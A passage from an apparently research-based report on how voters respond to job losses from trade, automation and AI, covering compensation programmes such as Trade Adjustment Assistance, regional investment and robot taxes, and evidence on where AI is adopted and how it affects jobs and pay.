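Bad management was the exception. It barely changed support for import restrictions but raised support for financial help by about seven points. Import restrictions help employers as well as workers, and Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people did not want to reward managers for their mistakes. People therefore seem to care about who deserves help, not only how much the workers have lost.

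Outsourcing lowered support for financial help, but this doesn't show that people were less willing to help the workers. Respondents could choose only one response, so anyone who wanted financial help and another response had to drop one. The sample was also younger and better educated than the country as a whole, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the percentages.

### Blaming foreigners for what machines did

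In *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, Mutz (2021) ran two experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which some people were told that trade had caused the loss of manufacturing jobs and others that automation had. The explanation affected their support for international trade, how upset they were about the losses, and whether they thought tariffs could bring the jobs back. Among white Americans, blaming trade also strengthened the feeling that their country was superior to others, even when only one person had lost a job.

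The study also found that public discussion in 2018 mostly blamed trade for the loss of manufacturing jobs. A worker replaced by a machine would have heard far more about foreign competition than about automation.

Foreigners may also be easier to resent than machines. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that offshoring is politically powerful because, unlike automation, it benefits an identifiable group of outsiders. Hirschman and Rothschild likewise expected people to be less patient when foreigners took the new opportunities. The argument may apply less well to AI if people come to see a few companies or their owners as the group that gains.

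Wu (2021), reviewed in Buzzelli's *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* (2023), argues that workers whom machines could replace tend to misplace the blame on immigrants and globalisation. Wu attributes this to heavy media coverage of globalisation, people's familiarity with technology, and politicians who gain from blaming outsiders. The evidence comes from a 2016 survey of Americans, not an experiment. The pattern also appeared among workers such as teachers and waiters, who face little foreign competition, so a sensible fear of imports can't easily explain it.

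Buzzelli used a 2020 survey in which about 15,000 employed people in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom rated how worried they were about technological change, globalisation and migration. People with more routine jobs, and people in regions that had added more robots, were more worried about migration but no more worried about technology. Exposure to Chinese imports was only weakly and unreliably linked to worry about globalisation.

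Buzzelli found that the link was about as strong among better-off people as among people with little education, low incomes or insecure contracts. If the link arose because workers threatened by machines expected to compete with migrants for low-skilled jobs, it should be strongest among the less well-off. Direct competition for jobs is therefore a less likely explanation.

This is still only indirect evidence of misplaced blame. The survey measured how worried people were about migration "for yourself and/or your country", not whether they thought migrants had taken anyone's job. A machine operator may worry about migration for reasons unrelated to his work. Buzzelli adjusted for education, political views and job insecurity, but people in routine jobs may differ from others in ways the survey did not cover. Mutz's experiments are better evidence that blame affects attitudes, because she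 assigned the explanations at random.

### Losing status without losing a job

According to the research Buzzelli reviews, routine occupations shrink much as German factory work did, mainly because employers hire fewer young people, so most workers already in them keep their jobs. But these workers' careers often stall, while promotions go to colleagues whose skills fit the new technology.

Thomas Kurer argued in 2020 that automation affects these workers' politics mainly by lowering their standing in society. Suppose a payroll clerk has worked in the same office for twenty years. She still has her job and her pay has kept up with prices, so she does not appear in any count of people harmed by automation. But the company now fills its management jobs with graduates, and software does the calculations that other staff used to ask her about, so she may feel that people like her used to matter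 more.

Loss of status could explain why workers threatened by machines worry about migrants. Buzzelli cites psychological research suggesting that people who feel their group is losing value often become hostile to lower-status groups. He calls his explanation tentative because his survey did not measure status loss. Ruling out competition for low-skilled jobs does not show that status loss is the cause.

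If Kurer is right, the lag can last longer for status than for income. A pay rise may end the clerk's financial disadvantage without making her feel more respected. Status also depends on comparison with others, so it is harder than income to raise for everyone at once.

### What people do when they learn about automation

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, ran three studies to test whether people would blame trade less if they knew more about automation. She told people about automation's threat to jobs and then asked about trade, immigration and policies to prepare workers. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people remained opposed to immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was a much larger risk to jobs. In a statement quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), Zhang says the information also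 did not increase support for policies to prepare workers.

Fairness may help explain such results. In Ladreit's *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (2022), reading a story about automation did not increase Americans' support for government intervention. The participants did not think automation was especially unfair to workers, and they thought firms were justified in automating. Ladreit also links the result to how vulnerable people feel. Someone who thinks machines threaten only other people's jobs has less reason to demand protection.

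Information about people's own jobs seems to matter more. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed a representative sample of American workers about their fear of losing their jobs to robots or AI. Giving workers estimates of the risk of job loss in their own occupations changed the levels of taxation and government payments they preferred. Some workers may have learned that their jobs were safer than they had feared, so the estimates need not make everyone want more redistribution.

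Zhang and Ladreit ran their studies before many people had used a capable AI system at work. Office workers who have since watched software do part of their jobs may feel more vulnerable than Ladreit's participants did and react more strongly to the same story.

More recently, researchers have studied whether AI could provoke a backlash like the one against globalisation. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues report a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people. In such an experiment, people choose between imaginary options whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters to them and, for example, how many lost jobs they would accept in return for lower prices. Magistro and colleagues argue that attitudes to AI and to globalisation have common foundations. If so, people may judge AI partly by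 whether they share its gains, and experiments that mention only job losses would miss part of what shapes their attitudes.

Party politics could change these attitudes. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes another study by the same team, which found that North Americans disagree deeply about AI's economic effects. The divisions tend to follow party lines, and politicians could easily exploit them. Di Tella and Rodrik found a similar divide over older technology. A closure caused by automation raised support for import restrictions by eight points among Trump supporters but hardly at all among Clinton supporters.

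People who want the government to act may disagree about what it should do. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, distinguish compensating workers from preventing technological change. A translator might want a law that requires human translators in court, while a warehouse worker might prefer higher unemployment benefits. They would appear to agree in a survey whose only question was whether the government should "do more".

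### Trust and satisfaction with democracy

The clearest evidence on views of the political system still comes from European voting surveys, which Anelli and colleagues used to link exposure to robots with dissatisfaction with government and democracy. They found that more exposed people also had a gloomier view of the economy and lower well-being. They suggest that these attitudes may help explain why exposure to robots leads people to vote for the radical right.

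Golin and Rauh found that Americans who were more afraid of losing their jobs to robots or AI also had more populist attitudes, which usually include distrust of politicians and other elites. But this link doesn't show that fear reduced their trust, because someone who already distrusts elites may be quicker to believe that companies will replace workers and that the government will let them.

Dissatisfaction with democracy is also an imperfect measure of lost legitimacy, because people who say in a survey that democracy works badly may still accept the result when their party loses. It would be better to ask whether they would accept a decision that hurt them if it came from a fair process.

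The experiments by Di Tella and Rodrik, by Zhang, and by Ladreit measured views about policy, so they don't show whether news of job losses weakens support for democracy itself. A person can want higher taxes on companies because she trusts the government to spend the money well. If she has lost that trust, she may want no new programme, even if she is angry about automation.

### From answers to actions

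Di Tella and Rodrik's participants read an article about a factory closure, which is very different from living through one. They answered right after reading it and spent an average of less than seven minutes on the whole survey. A laid-off worker may talk about the closure for months with former colleagues, union officials and politicians, and may change his mind about the cause several times.

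Survey respondents also don't bear the consequences of their answers, so someone who chooses import restrictions doesn't have to pay more for clothes. Participants may try to give the answers they think researchers want, but Di Tella and Rodrik cite research suggesting that this bias is usually modest. The bias should distort comparisons between groups less than the overall percentages, since each person saw only one version of the article and could not easily guess what the researchers were comparing.

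Experiments are more useful for predicting which arguments will work than for predicting how many people will act on them. After reading about outsourcing to Cambodia, Clinton supporters were about as likely to favour import restrictions as Trump supporters in the control group. This suggests a politician could win support for tariffs with stories about foreign competition. But an opponent might reverse the effect just as easily with stories about higher prices.

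Stated intentions can also differ from what happens in practice. Golin and Rauh found that American workers who were more afraid of automation were more likely to say they intended to join a union. But if jobs move to industries with weak unions, as they did in western European regions with more robots, a worker who sincerely intends to join a union could end up in a job without one.

AI could still cause a backlash despite Zhang's results. Her participants read about jobs that machines might take in the future, whereas the voters in the robot studies lived in places where machines had already taken some. People may ignore a warning about automation and still react strongly when they lose their own jobs to it.

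## What happened when governments compensated the losers

Compensation means transfers, services, retraining or investment intended to make up for losses from economic change. It can help people who lost out benefit sooner, and it can change how they vote or how much they trust the government. A programme can do one without the other, for example by helping workers who give the government no credit for it.

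### Aid to workers who lost their jobs

In 1962 the United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for workers who lost their jobs to imports. In recent decades it typically provided training worth about $10,000 a year for two years, plus about $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits.

Workers who choose to retrain may differ from those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups can mislead. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided this problem by studying the investigators who decided on petitions for aid. The Department of Labor assigned petitions mainly by workload, and some investigators approved many more than others in the same industry. Whether a group of laid-off workers got help therefore depended partly on which investigator happened to get their petition.

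Hyman followed about 300,000 workers. Those who received aid gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without aid. About two-thirds of the gain came from more time in work and a third from higher pay. In areas with high unemployment, aid recipients were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. Few American factory workers moved or changed industry after Chinese imports arrived.

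By the tenth year, the retrained workers no longer earned more per year than the others. TAA therefore seems to have sped up their recovery without making it more complete. The gains faded only in states with short training courses, so longer courses might have had a more lasting effect.

An earlier evaluation was much less favourable. In 2012, the research firm Mathematica estimated a net loss to society of about $54,000 per participant, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026). But Mathematica followed workers for only four years, and many of them finished training during the Great Recession. Hyman's comparison is more convincing, though he estimates a return on the programme's costs of between 0% and 9.1% a year, so the programme may only have broken even.

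Wage insurance, a smaller part of TAA, got people back to work faster. Workers aged 50 or older who took a lower-paid job received up to half the difference in wages for up to two years, capped at $10,000 in total. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) describes a study that compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years and total earnings by more than $18,000 over four years. The extra taxes and lower unemployment payments covered the cost. A much larger programme might do less for workers, because employers could offer lower wages knowing the government would make up part of the difference.

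Most workers hurt by trade received nothing from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). According to Leibenluft, Chinese imports eliminated as many as two million jobs, while TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Many others turned to disability benefits. In the 2013 study by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker brought $8 more per person in disability benefits but only 23 cents more in TAA. Kim and Pelc, in *How Are Workers Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?*, used records of individual petitions and found that the increase in TAA was 1.7 to 3.3 times as large, which is still less than a dollar per person.

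Applying was complicated, and many workers had never heard of the programme. Kim and Pelc found that people in districts whose legislators criticised TAA were less likely to petition for it. This held even among legislators of the same party. Political criticism may therefore have made the programme less useful by discouraging workers from applying.

### Aid, votes and trust

TAA seems to have reduced the political backlash where it reached people. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit 2011) examines the change in the president's vote share between 2000 and 2004. Voters punished George W. Bush more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, but they punished him less where more of the affected workers had qualified for aid. *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), a summary of the study, reports that Bush lost one vote for every 7.1 jobs lost to foreign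 competition.

Aid also seems to have reduced demand for tariffs. *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* (Kim and Pelc, 2021) found fewer requests for protection in counties with a history of successful TAA petitions, after accounting for how hard trade had hit them. Successful petitions also helped Democratic candidates. Leibenluft adds that rejected petitions did not reduce requests for protection, which suggests that the aid mattered and not just applying for it. Still, counties that win aid may differ in other ways, such as having better-organised workers.

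*Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration* (Balcazar and Lee, 2025) comes closer to isolating an effect because it uses differences in how quickly investigators worked. The law allowed 40 days for a decision, but the average in 2009 was 153. In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, where news of delays was most likely to spread, a delay of about 100 more days raised Donald Trump's 2016 vote share by about 3 percentage points. The effect was similar whether the investigator approved or rejected the petition.

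Among union members, a similar delay also lowered trust in government by about 9 points, mostly because more of them thought the government wasted money. The survey was relatively small, but it provides some of the most direct evidence that poorly run compensation can damage legitimacy. A laid-off worker who waits five months for a decision may have used up her savings before help arrives.

### Investment in places

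The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which the US government created in 1933, built dams, roads and a canal in one of the country's poorest regions. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) compared the TVA's 163 counties with similar areas, including some where Congress had considered creating similar authorities but never did. The federal subsidy peaked in the early 1950s at about 10% of the average household's income and had almost ended by 1960.

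Between 1940 and 1960, manufacturing employment grew 10 to 12 percentage points faster per decade in the TVA counties than in the comparison areas. It kept growing about 3 points faster per decade for the next forty years, long after the subsidies had stopped, but the region lost its early gains in farm jobs. Factory wages hardly changed, though family incomes seem to have risen because factories paid better than farms.

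The TVA therefore shortened the regional lag, though this took decades. County data can't show whether the factory jobs went to the farm workers of 1933 or to newcomers. The region also had little industry to begin with, so its success is weaker evidence about towns that have lost theirs.

Factories become more productive when they are near each other, but Kline and Moretti estimate that other places lost as much from this effect as the valley gained. The country still gained overall because the dams and roads themselves made manufacturing more productive. They put the total benefits at $23.8 billion and the costs at $17.3 billion.

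The European Union also spends heavily on its poorer regions. *Going NUTS* (Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich, 2010) found that this funding raised growth in income per person but not employment. *Populist voting and losers' discontent* (Albanese, Barone and de Blasio, 2022) studied its political effect by comparing Italian municipalities on either side of the border of the area eligible for the most generous funding. Both sides had faced similar economic shocks. More funding reduced the populist vote in the 2013 election by about 9% of its average, or about 2.7 percentage points for a party with 30% of the vote.

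In a VoxEU column, the same economists report that the funds also reduced turnout by 9 percentage points. Some people who would have cast a protest vote may have stayed home, so a lower populist vote doesn't necessarily mean they had regained confidence in other parties. The effect was the same whether the money went into investment or consumption, so voters may have been responding to the money itself more than to lasting development.

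The amount of money seems to matter too. According to EUROPP's *How European Cohesion Policy funds shape local elections* (2025), Italian mayors won by larger margins when their towns received more EU money, but only where the funding was above the median.

### Taking support away

Thiemo Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) examines the benefit cuts that Britain began in 2010, which were larger in places that depended more on benefits. The cuts came to £914 a year per working-age adult in Blackpool, a poor seaside town, and £177 in the City of London. Support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union, rose more in districts with larger cuts, and the difference appeared only after the cuts began.

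Poor districts lost the most from the cuts and might have turned to UKIP anyway. Fetzer therefore also followed individuals, including tenants who lost housing benefit because they had a spare bedroom. These tenants became more likely to support UKIP and to feel that public officials did not care about people like them. He concludes that Britain might have voted to stay in the EU if the cuts had not happened. Leave won by only 51.9% to 48.1%, but this conclusion is less certain than the others because it depends on how support for UKIP translated into votes to leave.

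The British case suggests that ending compensation early can turn voters against a government, particularly where welfare payments had been making up for lost industry. It doesn't show that an equal increase in benefits would have won those voters back, because people may react more strongly to losing benefits than to gaining them.

### Tariffs that won votes without bringing jobs

Governments can also try to protect jobs instead of compensating the people who lose them. In 1976 five of the six members of the US trade commission recommended protecting the American shoe industry from imports. President Gerald Ford refused and offered shoe workers Trade Adjustment Assistance. By the 1970s unions were calling the programme "burial insurance", because they saw it as a poor substitute for protecting jobs.

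Trump made the opposite choice in 2018 and 2019, with tariffs aimed mostly at China. In *Help for the Heartland* (2024), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck compared commuting zones that the trade war affected to different degrees. The tariffs did not change employment in the protected industries. Other countries' retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming, and federal subsidies to farmers offset only part of the loss. Yet people in the protected areas became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020 and to elect Republicans to Congress.

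Voters may have seen the tariffs as proof that someone was on their side, or they may have expected jobs that had not yet come. Support based on expected jobs should fade, like the hope of drivers stuck in Hirschman and Rothschild's tunnel, while support based on solidarity could last much longer. An election less than three years after the first tariffs came too early to show which explanation is right.

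Election results are therefore a poor guide to whether a policy helped anyone. Retraining raised participants' earnings by thousands of dollars, but most displaced workers never received it. Everyone in a steel town could hear about a steel tariff the day the president announced it. Politicians who want votes quickly may choose a policy like the tariff because voters notice it, even if retraining would help workers more.

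People don't seem to dislike compensation itself. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, far more people chose financial help for laid-off workers than chose import restrictions. Compensation might win more support if it arrived quickly, reached most of the people affected and was easy to recognise as a response to their loss.

### Slowing or taxing automation

If compensation often arrives late or not at all, a government could slow automation to give workers time to adjust. Economists have set out several conditions under which this would make sense.

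*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) assumes that older workers in routine jobs can't change occupation and that the government can't direct payments to them alone. A tax on robots raises these workers' wages by sustaining demand for their work. In the model, the best policy is to tax robots until these workers retire and then end the tax, because younger people have chosen other occupations. The case for the tax weakens if older workers can retrain or if the government can identify and pay those who can't.

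Beraja and Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* that firms can automate too fast even if the government doesn't value equality. Displaced workers need time to find new work, and they can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. They lose most from automation when they are shortest of money, while much of its benefit comes later. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. Slowing them down therefore helps during the transition, but not in the long run. If the government could fully cover workers' living costs while they looked for new jobs, this reason to slow automation would disappear.

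In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2023) calculate how large a tax on robots should be if income taxes alone can't fully correct the inequality that robots cause. Using American evidence on how robots affect wages at different income levels, they get a rate of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. The best rate could be close to zero in countries where robots have not lowered wages. In their model, technological progress is still worth having even with imperfect taxes, so the model supports a modest tax but not a ban.

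Delaying automation also has a cost. Suppose machines would save households $10 billion a year and cost displaced workers $5 billion a year for 15 years, or $75 billion in total. A three-year delay costs households $30 billion. If half the workers use the time to retire or find other work, the rest lose $2.5 billion a year for 12 years. Workers' losses then total $30 billion, so the delay saves them $45 billion. If only a tenth of the workers use the time, the delay saves them $21 billion, less than households lose. A delay is therefore worth most when workers know which jobs will disappear and can retire or find other work.

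### Proposals for sharing the gains from AI

In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, a list of possible policies. The list included national funds that would own stakes in AI and a programme like TAA for workers displaced by AI.

A public fund would address the unequal ownership of shares, and its payments could continue even if wages fell. But it would have to be enormous to make up for a lost job. A fund with $1 trillion of AI shares that paid out 4% a year would distribute $40 billion annually, or less than $120 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the same money went to one million displaced workers, each would receive $40,000 a year. The universal payment is easier to administer and everyone would notice it, but it would do little for a laid-off translator. The fund would also lose value if AI companies disappointed investors.

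Such funds can also take years to reach people. In 2025 Congress created investment accounts for every American child born between 2025 and 2028, each with $1,000 in funds that track the US stock market. The children generally can't use the money until they turn 18, so a baby born in 2026 will wait until 2044.

Payments to communities that host data centres are quicker but compensate for a different loss. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay the full cost of the electricity its American data centres use and not to ask for local property tax breaks. This may help towns that worry about electricity bills and public services, but it doesn't help an office worker in another state who loses her job to AI.

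Some governments have chosen regions to receive AI investment. Britain's AI Growth Zones offer data centre developers faster planning and access to electricity, and in November 2025 the government promised each zone £5 million to help local people and firms use AI. That would be £10 per person in a zone of 500,000. The Tennessee Valley Authority received about $150 per resident a year at its peak, in 2000 prices, and its lasting gains came from factories that employed many people. Data centres need few permanent staff, so the zones are unlikely to have a similar effect unless they attract other employers.

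The evidence is strongest for helping displaced workers directly, especially through wage insurance. Leibenluft recommends that most help be available to all displaced workers, regardless of why they lost their jobs. A universal programme wouldn't need to establish who lost a job to AI, which could take an investigator months if, for example, a company dismissed 200 customer service staff after buying a chatbot and losing a big client.

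Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lapse in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. TAA's investigators have since moved to other posts, according to Balcazar and Lee, so a similar programme for AI would have to start by hiring and training new staff.

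## Where AI is used and who has gained so far

A government that wanted to compensate people who lose out because of AI would first have to identify them. The most detailed records show where people use AI, but that is a poor guide to where people lose jobs to it, since a clerk can lose her job to software she has never used. Companies that sell AI keep most of these records, and they can see how much people use their products but not what those people earn.

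### How quickly American states are evening out

*Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) measures how heavily each place uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A state with 2% of the country's working-age people and 3% of its Claude use scores 1.5. If everyone used Claude equally, every state would score 1.

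Between August and November 2025, use grew faster in states that had started with less. To estimate how long the remaining gap would last, Anthropic (2026) assumed that every state moves towards a score of 1 in the same way:

score this quarter = (score last quarter)^β

Here β is between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more slowly the states converge. On a logarithmic scale, each quarter's gap is β times the previous one, so the gap halves after ln(0.5)/ln(β) quarters. If β is 0.99, halving takes 69 quarters, or about 17 years, and a state that starts at 2 falls to about 1.4 in that time. If β is 0.77, halving takes 2.65 quarters, or about eight months.

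Anthropic chose 0.99 as a benchmark because it roughly matches the half-century that earlier technologies took to spread across the United States. The other rows of the table show Anthropic's estimates for Claude.

| Estimate | β | Gap halves in | Gap shrinks by 90% in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for earlier technologies | 0.99 | 17 years | 57 years |
| Simple comparison of states | 0.77 | 8 months | 2.2 years |
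| Corrected for sampling noise, larger states count more | 0.86 | 14 months | 3.8 years |
| Corrected for sampling noise, all states count equally | 0.89 | 18 months | 4.9 years |

Simply comparing the August and November scores exaggerates how fast states are converging. If the August sample happened to include many heavy users from Wyoming, the state's score would probably fall in November even if nobody there had changed their habits, and the fall would look like convergence. Anthropic therefore predicted each state's August score from its mix of occupations, which doesn't depend on who happened to be sampled. The corrected estimates are less precise, and the data can't rule out much slower convergence.

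Anthropic estimated in January 2026 that use per person could be equal across the states in two to five years. In March, Anthropic (2026) repeated the calculation with data from February and got five to nine years. Three more months of data roughly doubled the estimate, so neither range is a reliable forecast. But the states kept converging. The top five states' share of population-adjusted use fell from 30% to 24% between August and February. Anthropic's June report gave no new estimate.

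Even if the faster estimate is right, AI's gains may not spread ten times as fast as those of earlier technologies. The half-century figure describes how long jobs involving a technology took to spread, while Anthropic counts conversations with a chatbot. The internet also spread quickly, but it raised wages substantially in only 6% of American counties.

The data also cover only one company's users, who differ from the American workforce. About 9,700 regular Claude users answered a survey by Anthropic in 2026. Roughly 30% of them worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

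The state scores also leave out the use most likely to replace workers, because they count only conversations in Claude's own app. People using the app hand over a whole task less than half the time, while businesses that build Claude into their own software do so about three-quarters of the time.

### Metropolitan and rural counties

Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026) reports that 32.9% of working-age people in metropolitan counties use AI, compared with 21.7% in counties with smaller towns and 16.2% in rural ones. Microsoft counts people rather than conversations, including users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as its own Copilot.

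*Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how Microsoft produces these figures. The company starts with anonymous records from its users' computers, mostly desktops and laptops. Many rural counties have too few records, so a statistical model fills the gaps using data on neighbouring counties, the state, the local age mix and how urban the county is. The estimate for Harding County in New Mexico, which has 635 people, comes almost entirely from these other sources.

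The model treats rural counties as similar, so it would probably miss one that had adopted AI unusually fast. The gap between metropolitan and rural averages is more reliable. When Misra and colleagues removed a whole state from the data and predicted the figures for its larger counties from the rest of the country, the predictions were off by about two percentage points on average. No independent county data exist to check the estimates against, and Microsoft's users may differ from other people.

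Differences in age explain some of the pattern. AI use averages 28.6% in counties with many residents aged 18 to 24 and 20.3% elsewhere, and most of the 15 counties with the highest rates have a college or are near one. Much of the use there may be for coursework, which doesn't raise anyone's income yet.

After adjusting for age, income and how urban a county is, Misra and colleagues also found more AI use where more people work in professional services, information, finance and health care, and less where more people work in manufacturing, farming, construction and mining. Washington, D.C. has the highest AI use of the 35 largest metropolitan areas. Many of those near the bottom are older industrial regions, the kind of place that received the most robots.

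### Differences between and within other countries

Claude use is converging across American states but not across countries. According to Anthropic's March report, the 20 countries that use Claude most per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%. Income explains much of the difference between countries. A country with 1% higher income per person has about 0.7% more Claude use per person, so a country with twice the income per person has about 60% more.

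Microsoft's figures also show a gap in AI use between the Global North, which is mostly rich countries, and the Global South. Its report *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts the share of working-age people who used AI in the first quarter at 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South. In the second quarter the shares were 28.8% and 16.2%, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *微软报告* (2026). The gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but people in the North were still about 1.8 times as likely to use AI.

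Access to AI alone may do little for poorer countries. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supply, internet connections, skills and management among the obstacles to turning AI into productivity and jobs. Comin and Mestieri found much the same for earlier technologies.

Official surveys in Europe ask people directly whether they use AI, so the results don't depend on a company's records. In 2025, 32.7% of people in the European Union had used generative AI in the previous three months, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal. The share was 64% among those aged 16 to 24 and 7% among those aged 65 to 74. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* reports that national rates ranged from 48% in Denmark to 18% in Romania.

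*The geography of artificial intelligence in European regions* (Buarque, Casas and colleagues, 2026) looks within countries, comparing where companies patent AI, where people do work that AI could affect, and where workers and firms use it. Patents come mostly from a few rich regions in Germany, France, Sweden, the Netherlands and northern Italy. Jobs that AI could affect and use by individual workers are much more widespread, but formal adoption by firms is also concentrated in a few high-income areas.

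Many European workers therefore use AI on their own before their employer has an AI plan. An accountant in a poorer region might use a chatbot to finish a report an hour early, while a firm in Munich reorganises its whole accounts department around AI. Both count as users, but David's history of the electric motor suggests that most of the productivity gain comes from reorganisation. A country can also be strong in AI invention without using AI widely. Northern Italy is one of Europe's AI patent hubs, yet only 20% of Italians had used generative AI in 2025, one of the lowest rates in the EU.

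### Whether users get more done

In Anthropic's March report, people who had used Claude for at least six months had conversations that were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those of newer users. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 points when it also adjusted for country, purpose and the version of Claude.

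If people learn by using AI, places that started early could stay ahead even after use evens out. But experienced users may do better because more skilled people signed up early, and because people who got poor results quit before they could count as experienced. Claude itself also rated whether each conversation succeeded, so users who write clear prompts might get higher ratings without getting better work.

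In Anthropic's survey, 86% of respondents said AI had made them faster, 69% said it had improved the quality of their work, and 27% said it had saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. Those savings didn't depend on getting a raise or owning shares in an AI company. But the survey covered only people who still used Claude regularly, and people can misjudge their own speed.

*Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is better evidence because it counted finished work. It followed about 5,000 customer support agents at one company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more problems an hour. The newest and least skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced gained little. Experience in a job can therefore reduce the gains from AI, even though experience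 with AI can increase them.

In a more recent example, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per sales representative and processed more contracts as AI agents spread. Individual employees also produced more after they adopted new tools. By August 2026, the agents that staff worked with interactively were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked.

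Human attention then became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so employees began building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is far from a typical employer, however, and it sells the product it was studying. Demand for AI was also growing fast, which would have raised sales per representative even if the sales staff had worked as before.

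Studies of more ordinary firms conflict. *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2024) reviews AI research from before ChatGPT. American listed companies that invested in AI grew faster in sales and employment, mainly because they developed new products. But two other studies found that workplaces in the United States and India that adopted AI hired fewer people for non-AI jobs. As with robots, results for individual firms don't show what happened to the surrounding region.

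### Exposure in cities and offices

Robots replaced physical work in factories, so they most affected towns that made cars. Generative AI mostly produces text and code. In February 2026, 35% of conversations in Claude's app were about tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, and businesses were increasingly using Claude for office work such as sorting emails and processing documents. These jobs are most common in cities.

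City workers may therefore be the first both to gain from AI and to lose work to it. Industrial towns face less risk at first, but they may still lose work to it. A town that recovered from the loss of its factory by bringing in a call centre is exposed to AI through those newer jobs.

Huang's study is one of the few to examine AI's effects on whole local labour markets. She compared 722 American commuting zones from 2010 to 2021, using the same method as the robot studies. She defined AI as five technologies, including machine learning, voice recognition and self-driving vehicles for factories and warehouses. San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Boston were among the most exposed areas.

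The employment rate fell by 1.25 percentage points more in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure to AI than in one at the 25th. Most of the losses were in manufacturing and in less-skilled services, such as shops and transport. There was no clear loss in highly skilled services. Employment fell more for men than for women, and more for people aged 16 to 25 or over 46 than for those in between.

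Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, Huang used European adoption data and an older mix of jobs, in her case from 1990. She also adjusted for robots and Chinese imports, and found that zones later exposed to AI had not been losing jobs between 1980 and 2010.

The effect is still surprisingly large. Her figures imply that a difference of only about 0.13 percentage points in the share of firms using a typical AI technology lowered the employment rate by almost one percentage point. One possible reason is that firms that adopt AI are often large, so a small share of firms employs many people. But the measure may also reflect something else about these industries. Her data end before the release of ChatGPT, so they are limited evidence about the AI that office workers use now.

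### What has happened to jobs and pay since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence of job losses from generative AI is about young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by about 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The losses were mostly in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them.

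The comparison allows for anything that affected all of a firm's staff equally, such as a fall in its sales. Causes that hit junior office staff in particular are harder to rule out. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic may have cut back on beginners first. The decline also began just after ChatGPT appeared, which seems too early for AI to explain all of it.

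Denmark, one of the countries that use AI most, had no such losses in the first two years. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. AI chatbots had no detectable effect on either, and the data were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time, or just over an hour in a 37-hour week, but very little of that gain led to higher pay.

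Both studies can be right. An employer can stop hiring graduates without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. When robots arrived, German factories similarly kept their workers but hired fewer young people. Denmark and the United States also differ in how employers hire and dismiss staff. The Danish data end in 2024, when chatbots could do much less than today's agents.

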